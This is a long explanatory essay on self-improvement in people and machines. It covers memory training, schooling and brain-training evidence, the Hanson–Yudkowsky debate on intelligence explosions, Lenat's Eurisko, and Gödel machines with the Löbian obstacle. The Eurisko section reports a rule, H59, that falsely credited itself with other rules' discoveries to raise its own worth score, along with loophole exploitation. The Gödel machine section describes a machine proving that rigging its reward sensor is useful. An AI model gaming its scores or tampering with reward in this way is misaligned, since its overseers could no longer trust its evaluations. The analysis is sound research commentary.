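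SF had started to treat the digits as running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group of digits could not be a time, he turned it into a year or an age, so 896 became 89.6, the age of a very old man. After about 100 sessions he could code 95 percent of the digits this way.

He also needed to recall the groups in the right order. Before each trial he decided how to divide the string into groups of three or four digits, and how to combine those into larger groups. Later he added another level above those. Three levels with four items in each group can hold 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 digits, without any group having more than four items to keep track of. Another trainee coded digits as dates and times of day, and at first she improved about as fast as SF. But she tried to hold all her codes in short-term memory, got stuck at four codes, or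 about 18 digits, and gave up after about 100 hours.

SF's short-term memory did not grow. He still rehearsed no more than about six digits at a time, and his span for consonants was the same as before. When his average span was 16 digits, Chase and Ericsson tested him with two kinds of strings. His span fell by about 20 percent on strings that he couldn't turn into running times, and rose by more than 25 percent on strings in which every group could be a running time. So he had learned a method for memorising digits that relied on what he already knew about running. Three months into the experiment, he could distinguish 210 categories of running time.

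Chess masters have a similar advantage. After looking at a position for five or ten seconds, they can recall it almost perfectly, while a novice recalls three or four pieces. If the pieces are placed at random, masters do as badly as everyone else. Chase and Ericsson also describe an experiment in which people learned go and gomoku, two games that use the same board and stones. The participants then saw the same arrangement of stones twice, once as a go position and once, rotated and with the colours reversed, as a gomoku position. Each time, they recalled the patterns that mattered in the game they had in mind almost twice as well as those that mattered in the other game.

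Chase and Ericsson also taught SF's method to a second runner, DD. He learned it easily and reached 68 digits, but it took him 286 sessions. Although he had the method from the start, he did not improve faster than SF, who had to invent it. Part of the skill seems to come from practice, which makes coding and recall quicker, and DD could not get that part from an explanation.

### Schooling, brain training and study skills

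Schools teach more widely useful skills than a code for digits, and schooling raises scores on intelligence tests. Because abler children also tend to stay in education longer, researchers measure this effect by finding people whose schooling differed for some other reason. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined many such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that their meta-analysis covered 142 estimates from 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants, and that each year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

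*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives the results by type of study. Starting school a year earlier added 5.23 points. Researchers can estimate this effect by comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for school entry. An extra year of basic education added 2.06 points, and an extra year of higher education added 1.20.

The figure for higher education is the least certain because it comes from studies that adjust for earlier intelligence test scores, which measure ability imperfectly. If the people who went to university were already more able than their scores suggested, the adjustment would be too small, and the studies would wrongly attribute the remaining difference to university. Allowing for this error makes the estimated effect smaller.

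A reform in Norway provides better evidence. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes how the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, with different areas making the change at different times. Researchers compared the scores of more than 100,000 men on a test they took at 19, when they entered military service. They estimated a gain of 3.7 points per extra year of schooling, so the two added years would raise scores by about half a standard deviation.

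It is less clear what these points consist of. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school might give pupils knowledge and strategies that help with reasoning problems, make them better at taking tests, or stimulate changes in the brain. The gains seem to extend beyond memorised facts. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that schooling raised both working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

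For self-improvement, the more important question is whether a year of school makes the next year more productive. If it did, the gains would grow from year to year. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's estimates are smaller at later stages of education, which suggests diminishing returns but doesn't prove them, because the later estimates also come from different study designs.

A more direct approach is brain training aimed at working memory, which so much thinking depends on. The hope is that it will produce far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike those practised, but the measured gains are small. *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies of healthy people, with 3,492 participants in total. Some trained on span tasks, in which they recalled a list after a short delay, and others on updating tasks, in which they kept track of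 a list as it changed. Compared with a control group, updating training improved abilities other than working memory, including reasoning, mathematics and school achievement, by 0.12 standard deviations, while span training improved them by 0.008. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is considered small.

The results for fluid intelligence alone are no better. *Can we enhance working memory?* pooled 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants and found a gain of 0.007 standard deviations, about a tenth of an IQ point. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 1.8. The paper also found no sign that larger gains in working memory came with larger gains in fluid intelligence. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches the same conclusion from a meta-analysis of other meta-analyses. The training may still have some use, since *Examining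 Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* cites twelve randomised trials in which it made people less inattentive in daily life.

These programmes are short, with a median of seven hours of training among the studies that Fu and colleagues combined, whereas a school year takes hundreds. Longer training might produce far transfer, but SF trained for more than 200 hours and got no better at remembering letters. At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that practice on one task helps with another to the extent that the two have elements in common. This may be a better explanation than the length of training, because reading and arithmetic are elements of far more tasks than a code for digits is.

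On Thorndike's account, good study methods ought to transfer widely, because people use them in every subject. Conway-Smith and West (2024), in *Toward Autonomy*, distinguish learning to do a task better from learning how to learn it better. A student who notices that she studies best in the morning is learning how to learn. They point out that people get most learning strategies from teachers and books, then make them automatic through practice. This saves effort, but people often fail to check whether an automatic habit still works. Cognitive behavioural therapists therefore encourage clients to review their coping strategies from time to time.

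There is little evidence that teaching people how to learn makes them generally smarter. In *Changes in university students cognitive-linguistic performance following a structured didactic intervention*, students practised organising talks, writing, reading and monitoring their own understanding, and their test results improved. But the tests resembled the exercises, so the gains may not extend to anything else. A method of study could still be very valuable without raising IQ, because a student who learns twice as much from each book will know far more after ten years. An intelligence test at the end of a course would not measure most of that benefit.

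### Writing, mathematics and science

Someone with a pencil can match SF's record without any of his training by writing down 82 digits at one per second, and she can do the same with letters. Like SF's code, writing doesn't enlarge short-term memory, but it makes the limit matter much less in almost every subject. Mathematical notation helps in a similar way. To multiply 4,827 by 396 on paper, she only has to repeatedly multiply one digit by another and add what she carried, while the paper stores the rest. Very few people could have invented this procedure, but most can learn it as children.

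The experimental method makes people better at checking ideas. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six pairs of sailors with scurvy the same diet but a different remedy for each pair. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The method is meta-knowledge because the same kind of comparison works for other remedies and other diseases. Even so, the Royal Navy did not routinely issue lemon juice to its sailors until 1795.

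In Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, Hanson argues that science depended on having enough people in contact with one another. He suspects that people had tried something similar many times before, in communities too small to keep it going, and he sees no need to suppose that anybody's brain had changed. Yudkowsky agrees that science and the division of labour made progress faster without any change in the brain. He first said that knowledge grew roughly exponentially, then had doubts. The production of goods has clearly grown exponentially, but he wasn't sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history.

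This is a much better record than any individual's. The gains add up because people inherit methods they could not have invented, and then add to them. The record supports the critical rationalists' claim that a mind can improve a great deal without changing its machinery. But we can't infer from it how fast a mind could improve if it changed both its knowledge and its machinery.

### Engelbart's plan

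In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed to speed this process up deliberately. His report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, described computer tools that would help people think. His team would build such tools, use them to build better ones, and so on. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. They saw hypertext, video conferencing, email and a mouse, which the public had never seen.

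Hanson used Engelbart to test an idea about runaway growth. He had imagined a firm called UberTool, which keeps improving its own tools in private until it can suddenly take over most industries, and he thought Engelbart had come closer to this than anyone. Engelbart had a head start of many years on the most powerful invention of the century, and he chose tools that were unusually good for making more tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. The tools had not made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson explains this by arguing that a few key insights are rarely enough. A tool also needs thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

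Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had underestimated how much of the work of thinking happens in the brain rather than in its tools. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of a writer's effort goes into using a typewriter, then a word processor that he expects to make her 20 percent more productive will make her only 2 percent more productive. The word processor helps her move sentences around, but her brain still has to come up with them, and no software can change how her brain does that.

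If tools make a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of the time it took before. When *f* is one tenth, even doing that part instantly saves only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to the technical progress the team relies on. If the team produces only 1 percent of that progress and gets the rest from chipmakers and other programmers, making its own work 50 percent more productive raises the total by only 0.5 percent.

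Hanson found it hard to believe that modern computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than they were in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that even a 50 percent gain would not be very impressive here, because the important question is whether a gain leads to further gains. Their explanations are compatible on that point, since the slow part was human work, whether it was the thinking of Engelbart's team or work in the rest of the industry. They disagree about what would happen if a machine could do that work too.

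### Does human history predict what an AGI would do?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that people's experience is a poor guide to how fast an AI could improve itself. People have gained a great deal from farming, science and computers, but they could not use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the basic algorithms their neurons run. An AI could make all three kinds of change to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours.

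He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. The first reactor, in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. By analogy, a self-improving AI's gains will die out if *k* is below 1, as in Chalmers's case where each gain is half the size of the last. If *k* is slightly above 1, progress will resemble economic growth, and if it is far above 1, the result will be an intelligence explosion. On this view, human civilisation has kept *k* a little above 1 even though nobody could upgrade their brain.

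An AI that can upgrade itself has one more way to use its effort. Unless it makes mistakes, this option can't leave it worse off, since it can decline to use it. But the option might help very little, as Yudkowsky himself acknowledges. In many problems, each step forward takes several times as much computation as the one before, and finding better ways to think could be one of those problems.

In the 2008 debate he used human evolution as evidence that it isn't. He noted that human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people build things far beyond what chimpanzees can. Evolution also does not seem to have taken longer and longer to produce each advance towards human intelligence. He infers that modest changes to brains can make an enormous difference, and that the returns had not started to diminish by the time humans evolved.

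Hanson draws a different lesson from the same comparison. He thinks our ancestors' main advantage was culture, which let them accumulate discoveries. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but they pass on too little for it to build up. Language, free hands and wider travel let humans pass on enough, and this didn't require a great improvement in individual thinking.

Even if Hanson is right, some change in our ancestors' bodies or brains made culture possible, so changing a mind's machinery can open up a new way of improving. But a species can gain culture for the first time only once, and an AGI trained on human writing would already have access to it. We could not assume that the AGI's next change would have as large an effect as language did. The comparison with chimpanzees therefore supports Yudkowsky less than it first seems to.

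Hanson argues more broadly that feedback loops are not new. Tools have always helped people make other tools, and innovations have always led to more innovations. Dozens of such factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but he counts only the arrival of humans, farming and industry as having greatly and lastingly increased the rate of growth. Each seems to have depended on better ways to spread innovations, and the gains were shared more widely each time. He grants that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be new. But most new factors have not transformed growth, so he wants a specific reason to expect that this one would.

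Three events are very few to generalise from, and Hanson describes them as a weak guide. The argument is also strongest against the idea that a single AI could overtake the rest of the world within weeks. It does not rule out rapid improvement by many AIs that share their discoveries, which is closer to what Hanson expects.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagree about how much it helps to know one's faults. Yudkowsky thinks scientists spend so much time on false trails and cherished bad ideas that correcting these faults would make the thinking part of science at least a thousand times as fast. Hanson answers that he can tell when a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to build a car. This is a good reply, because people can recognize a fault without knowing how to fix it. Psychologists can list many human biases, and the evidence on brain training shows that knowing working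 memory is a bottleneck has done little to help people overcome it.

In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares argues that AlphaZero refuted the idea that the power lies in human culture, because it went far beyond what people had learned. This is some evidence against Hanson's view, at least in board games, where a program can produce its own experience and the rules determine who won. AlphaZero's learning procedure stayed the same throughout, so its success is not evidence for self-modification. Soares accepts that Yudkowsky did not expect people to get so far with large neural networks that nobody understands. He adds that the argument from self-improvement was meant to show how far AI would surpass people, whatever route it took. A commenter objects that Yudkowsky's own institute had planned to build a self-improving AI.

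The same history partly supports Hanson. In his later book *The Age of Em*, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says 60 years of AI research had shown that high-level design has only a modest effect on how well systems perform. Much of the progress since then has come from giving networks more data and computing power, which fits his view that a mind's content matters more than its architecture. But a machine can acquire content much faster than a person can.

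### Chiang's objection

The science fiction author Ted Chiang used human experience to make a different argument in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes the essay as examining the fear that AI programs will endlessly design better versions of themselves. Chiang argues that no one, however clever, knows how to make a person smarter, so we have little reason to expect an AI to know how to make itself smarter. According to *Until Its Time Comes*, a blog post that quotes him, he does think that recursive self-improvement happens, but in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals.

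Governments raise IQ when they extend schooling, so the claim about people is too strong if taken literally. But nobody has found a treatment that makes a person smarter and therefore better at finding the next treatment. SF became almost twelve times as good at remembering digits, but there is no evidence that he became better at inventing memory systems.

The inference from people to machines is weaker, and another blog reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, disputes it. We know so little about improving brains partly because we can't experiment on them freely. Programmers can copy a program, change one part of the copy, compare the two and undo the change, and they do this every day, but no one can do it with a person's brain circuits. Programmers also know some reliable ways to make a neural network more capable, such as making it larger and training it on more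 data, and an adult brain has no equivalent.

Chiang's point about civilisation may be right without limiting machines very much, since AGIs could form a community of the kind Hall described.

### Which human limits would a machine share?

An AGI could avoid several of the obstacles that people face, but others come from the task of improving and not from human biology.

| Limit | In people | In an AGI |
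|---|---|---|
| Copying | DD needed 286 sessions to acquire a skill that SF already had | It could copy a finished skill as a file |
| Speed | Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, by Yudkowsky's estimate | It could run faster on better hardware |
| Access to its own workings | People can't inspect or edit their own circuitry | It could read and change its code and weights |
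| Outside help | Engelbart's team depended on chipmakers and other programmers | It would depend on them too, until it could do their work |
| Experiments | Many take months or years, however fast the scientist thinks | The same, except where a computer can run the test |
| Narrow gains | SF's method did nothing for letters | Possibly the same, if what it learns is just as specific |

Yudkowsky's argument depends most on an AI's access to its own workings, but this advantage may be smaller than it sounds. Reading a neural network's weights is very different from understanding what they do. Yudkowsky also expected that an early AI would be too weak to improve itself for long, and that its makers would have to improve it using their own knowledge until its own improvements were large enough to lead to others.

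An AGI could get around some of its ignorance by trial and error. It could change a copy of itself, test the copy, and keep the change if the copy did better, without knowing in advance why the change would work. But it would need a test that can distinguish a smarter copy from one that has only become good at the test, and such a test is hard to design. For example, anyone who judged SF's memory by digits alone would have wrongly concluded that it had grown almost twelvefold.

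## Eurisko, a program that learned rules for finding rules

In the 1970s and early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built two programs that made discoveries by trial and error, guided by rules of thumb, or heuristics. The first, AM, used its heuristics to propose mathematical concepts. The second, Eurisko, could also use them to propose new heuristics. A heuristic for making discoveries is meta-knowledge, so Eurisko was an early test of whether a machine can become smarter by learning how to learn.

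### AM and its 250 rules

AM started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as equality and union. As Lenat (1976) explains in *AM*, the program stored each concept as a form with about two dozen slots, for its definition, examples, generalisations and so on, most of them blank at first. AM also had about 250 heuristics, which Lenat wrote by hand. It used them to propose tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and to attach reasons for doing each task. AM kept the tasks on a list called an agenda and always worked on the one with the best reasons.

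One heuristic was to loosen any test that almost everything fails. AM found very few pairs of equal sets, so it loosened the definition of equality to having the same number of members, a first step towards numbers. Another heuristic, for functions whose results can be ranked, was to study the inputs that give the most extreme results. If the function lists a number's divisors and the lists are ranked by length, the inputs at one extreme are the primes. AM later conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew everything that AM found on its own, though some of it was new to Lenat.

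*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of good concepts among its proposals fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. AM was now defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat had written its heuristics for sets, and they gave poor guidance about numbers. When he added new heuristics, the share of good concepts rose slightly. Believers in the "bootstrap fallacy" would have expected AM to stall like this. It could add to its knowledge, but it had no effective way to add to its meta-knowledge.

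### How one rule changed another

Lenat's solution was to store heuristics in the same kind of form as every other concept, so that one heuristic could work on another. In Eurisko, each heuristic had slots for when it applied, what it did and what results it had produced. It also had a worth score between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell with its usefulness to the program. A rule that created or revised chess strategies, for example, could also create or revise other rules, and could even revise itself.

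Lenat describes one such change in *EURISKO* (1983). A heuristic named H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic called for generalising anything with such a record, so Eurisko put that task on its agenda. A third heuristic then made a copy, H12′, and changed "and" to "or" between the conditions in its first test for relevance. H12′ passed this test much more often than H12 did, but it was actually relevant no more often, and the test was no quicker to run.

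Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One banned replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, another banned generalising that kind of relevance test at all, and a third banned changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were likely to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each only some of the time and recorded how well the rule performed. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent. Eurisko had therefore permanently changed how it made later changes, although it had learned only to avoid one kind of bad edit.

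Many of the edits were less instructive. Lenat (1981) logged a run on 20 March 1981 in which Eurisko applied a heuristic called H1 to H1 itself. H1 is a rule for making narrower versions of anything that occasionally works very well but usually produces rubbish, and H1 fitted that description. Eurisko chose slots at random and produced five variants. One had a shorter description, and another had a different number in the instruction that prints a message to the user. Two replaced H1's name with the name of a new variant in the code that calculates priorities and scores. Only the fifth changed the condition under which the rule applies. The log also contains a rule for deleting concepts whose worth has fallen too low, but only after Eurisko has had a chance to use other rules to learn from the failure.

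Improving rules also took a lot of effort. Lenat estimated that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the rule was good. The most general rules were the least productive. Generate-and-test, which resembles the critical rationalists' guessing and criticism, rarely produced a useful result without more specific guidance, and it had a low worth score. This is compatible with the critical rationalists' view that the speed of learning depends mainly on ideas.

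Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would improve its machinery too, so he represented its control loop, the code that chooses topics, tasks and rules, in the same editable form as everything else. But every change Eurisko made to this code caused a bug. Lenat attributed the failures to its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko occasionally improved other parts of its code, for example by substituting a faster test of whether two things are equal, but most such substitutions also caused bugs. Changing code is riskier than changing a heuristic, because one slightly wrong line can stop a large program working, whereas a slightly worse heuristic wastes some time.

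### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came in a science fiction war game called Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, following rules that filled well over a hundred pages. A ship had about fifty features with around ten options each, which gives roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs. Lenat had never played the game. He entered 146 concepts from the rules by hand and gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, close to what the game's designers had calculated to be the best possible.

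Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for rules to explain the result. If several rules fitted, it designed further fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. At first it altered fleets at random, but it soon used the rules it had found to choose its changes. According to Johnson, it ran about 10,000 simulated battles.

Eurisko's final fleet, which won the 1981 national tournament, had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the opponent destroyed 50 of these ships in four exchanges of fire but lost 19 of its own 20. Eurisko had also kept a tiny, agile ship that almost nothing could hit, after a lifeboat in one of the simulated battles survived for many rounds after the rest of its fleet was gone.

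Lenat inspected the program's work about every twelve hours of running time. He deleted heuristics that he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, adding that neither could have won alone. In his account, Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs, but he sometimes removed errors that would have wasted a great deal of time. So the win shows what Eurisko could do with a skilled person selecting its ideas, but it is hard to know how well it would have done without that help.

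The organisers then changed the rules, which made many of the best designs illegal or useless. They announced the final version only about a week before the 1982 tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year. But some of what Eurisko had learned still applied, including a rule that the best choice is usually near, but not at, an extreme. It designed a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour, almost the opposite of its earlier one, and won again. The organisers told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away.

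The second win is the best evidence that Eurisko had become a better learner, at least within this game. Some of the improvement may have been Lenat's, since he too had another year of experience. And as he acknowledged, most of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For instance, when a hit harmed a ship's crew, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. This trick depends on Traveller's rules and would be useless to a real navy.

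### Chips, simulated animals and mathematics

Lenat also tried Eurisko on the design of three-dimensional computer chips. Its rules about symmetry soon led it to a simple device that performs two logical operations at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was a useful device. Here too a person made an important decision. The engineer James Gibbons judged that the program was working in too much physical detail and had it design paths for electric current instead.

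A simulation of competing animals shows more clearly what the heuristics contributed. When mutations were random, the animals hardly improved. Eurisko then learned which changes tended to go well together and combined them, so that one animal might get thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears in a single generation. Lenat reports that the animals improved quickly with these rules.

Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. Eleven of these were useful heuristics, but none was a powerful new rule for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already searched the area too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

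### The rule that took credit for others' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat could not see at first why it rated so highly, so he monitored it. He found that H59 had never made a useful discovery itself, but added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture.

Eurisko's loopholes in Traveller were similar. In both cases the program found a way to raise a score without doing what the scoring system's designer intended. This was harmless in the tournament, where the aim was to win under the rules as written. But Eurisko was meant to use the worth score to decide which of its own rules to trust, and the score is useless for that if a rule can raise its own score.

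Eurisko's rules could edit any of its code, including any prohibition on claiming false credit, so Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not change it. This protected the score, but it also meant Eurisko could never improve that code. Designers of modern agents that edit their own code face the same trade-off.

Another heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. This heuristic was itself machine-written, and Eurisko happened to delete it early, before it could do much damage.

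### Why AM worked and then ran dry

Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown later proposed that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which Lenat wrote it. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checks that the thing is a set and that all its members are sets. If AM replaces "set" with "list" throughout, it gets a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp's inventor had drawn on the foundations of mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics, which in effect gave AM a helpful inductive bias.

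This stopped working as AM's concepts became more complicated. The early definitions were a couple of lines long, but later ones filled half a page, and a small change to half a page of code rarely produces anything useful. The problem was worse for heuristics, many of which had conditions or actions more than a page long. When Lenat first let AM's heuristics modify one another, almost every new rule was useless or harmful.

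Over several years he broke these blocks of code into dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then began to produce useful heuristics again. Eurisko proposed some new kinds of slot, but the improvement that made the others possible came mostly from its programmer, who had worked out why the earlier versions failed.

Ken Haase, who built a new version of Eurisko at MIT, thought this explanation was correct but incomplete. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he points out that AM's first definition of multiplication was only one edit away from its starting concepts, so an exhaustive search would have found it. AM's definitions of numbers and primes mattered more, because it could then use them as terms in further discoveries.

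AM reached the concept of number through a rule that looked for a standard way to represent equivalent things. It replaced every member of a collection with the symbol T, so every collection of three things became a row of three Ts. Lenat named these rows "Numbers". A second paper by Haase (1987), also titled *Discovery Systems*, explains that AM used this rule only once, because it recognised just a few kinds of equivalence between lists and could do nothing with the concept it had created. Haase concluded that a discovery process must be able to work on its own output. Otherwise the program will stop at the level it has reached, even if its latest discovery is good.

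Others could not easily test such explanations, because Lenat did not release Eurisko's code. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to learn why it succeeded and failed. Lenat later said he had kept no copy of either program. After his death in 2023, a programmer found files from both in a public archive of Stanford's old computers, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko with almost no changes, so the missing experiments are now possible, such as running the program without anyone removing its bad rules.

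### From Eurisko to Cyc

Lenat concluded that Eurisko needed far more everyday knowledge. He had to enter the basic concepts of each new subject by hand, and the program had no broad experience to draw analogies from. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down such knowledge in a form computers can use. According to the Alignment Forum's article on Eurisko, Cyc was originally meant to supply Eurisko with general knowledge.

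Eurisko's record only partly supports his diagnosis. In Traveller, Eurisko's ignorance was an advantage, because experienced players relied on ideas from real warfare that did not suit the game. It could manage without common sense there because the rulebook contained everything relevant and a simulation could test any fleet in half an hour or less.

Outside such a game, a simulation contains only what its makers already know. Lenat noted that a program experimenting in a simulated world built on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never discover Einstein's. Better heuristics would only help it find Newton's laws sooner. To get further, it would need new facts about the world, from experiments or from people. It would still need protection against rules like H59, which required only access to the list of discoverers and no knowledge of the world.

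## The Gödel machine and the problem of trusting a rewritten self

Every change that Eurisko made to its control loop caused a bug, and the program could not check in advance whether an edit would fail. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a system that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. Although the Gödel machine is a mathematical design and not a working system, it is still the clearest case of improvement by self-modification, because it can change any part of its software.

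### How the machine decides to rewrite itself

The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning algorithm, which deals with the outside world. A proof searcher runs alongside it and derives theorems from a list of axioms. Some axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial software is, how the environment may respond to the machine's actions, and what counts as success. Others supply arithmetic, logic and probability theory. A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own code.

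A utility function defines success, typically as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Time spent looking for proofs counts against it. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher tries out many short programs that each write a proof line by line. Every line must be an axiom, follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, or record something the machine has observed in its own memory, including inputs from outside.
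2. Such a program can also write a piece of code that would change the machine's software.
3. The searcher checks whether the latest line proves that running this code at a stated time would bring more utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. If it does, and the stated time has not yet passed, the machine runs the code. The code may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher and even the rule for accepting later changes.

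The searcher only has to determine which option would bring more utility, without calculating how much each would bring. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines. If the machine will run for a long time, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth the brief time needed to make it.

### What the optimality theorem promises

A program that accepts every small improvement can get stuck with a design that no further small change improves. Schmidhuber argues that this can't happen to a Gödel machine. If the machine leaves its software alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the utility of leaving the software alone already includes the benefit of any later rewrites. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that switching beats waiting for an alternative. This result, the global optimality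 theorem, assumes that someone has stated the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent.

"Optimal" means optimal given the axioms and the initial searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite, and until it finds one, it can perform no better than its original problem solver. The axioms can also be consistent but false, and if they misdescribe the hardware or the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Its makers therefore have to supply much correct knowledge at the start, although they can leave some facts about the environment uncertain.

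Requiring proof would not have fixed Eurisko's problem with the rule that was credited with other rules' discoveries. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11. If the machine could rig its sensor to produce that input, it could prove that rigging the sensor was useful. The proof would be correct, because the flaw would be in how the axioms define success.

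Useful proofs are also hard to find. Gödel showed that if a computer can list a consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those axioms. Some good rewrites may depend on such statements. Search time is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's searcher is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be huge. If the best program consists of 20 instructions from a language of 50, the factor is about 50²⁰, or 10³⁴. The machine could later replace this searcher with a better one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the first proof.

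In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) see the main practical difficulty as obtaining a suitable model and proof for changes to complex learning systems. A new way of training a neural network may work because of regularities in the data that nobody has written down as axioms, so researchers find out whether it works by trying it.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks a natural argument for letting a machine that acts only on proof hand over to a successor that does the same. The argument is that the successor uses the same axioms and rules, so whatever it proves is true and whatever it does will be good.

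Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic. The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and □φ means that T contains a proof of the statement φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if T can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

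Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add to T the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that T has no proof of φ. If T has no proof of φ, assuming that φ is false can't lead to a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. Assuming that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

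Now take a parent and a successor that both reason in T, and that both act only if they can prove that the action will achieve a goal G:

1. The parent needs to prove that if the successor takes some action *b*, then G will follow. Call this statement φ.
2. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take *b* only if T proves φ.
3. To get from there to φ itself, the parent needs □φ → φ.
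4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if T already proves φ. So the parent must find its own proof that *b* achieves G.

The parent can still approve a successor whose actions it has checked one by one, but a better successor is meant to handle situations the parent can't work through. The parent must therefore be able to trust the successor without predicting what the successor will do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle.

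Löb's theorem can also help programs trust each other. *Math for AI safety* discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Let φ be the statement that two FairBots will both cooperate with each other. If they found a proof of φ, they would both cooperate, which would make φ true. So □φ → φ holds for this φ, and Löb's theorem supplies a proof of φ. The successor's case is different because a proof that an action will achieve a goal doesn't cause the action to achieve it.

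### Agents that approve copies of themselves

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that would approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle and looked for ways around it.

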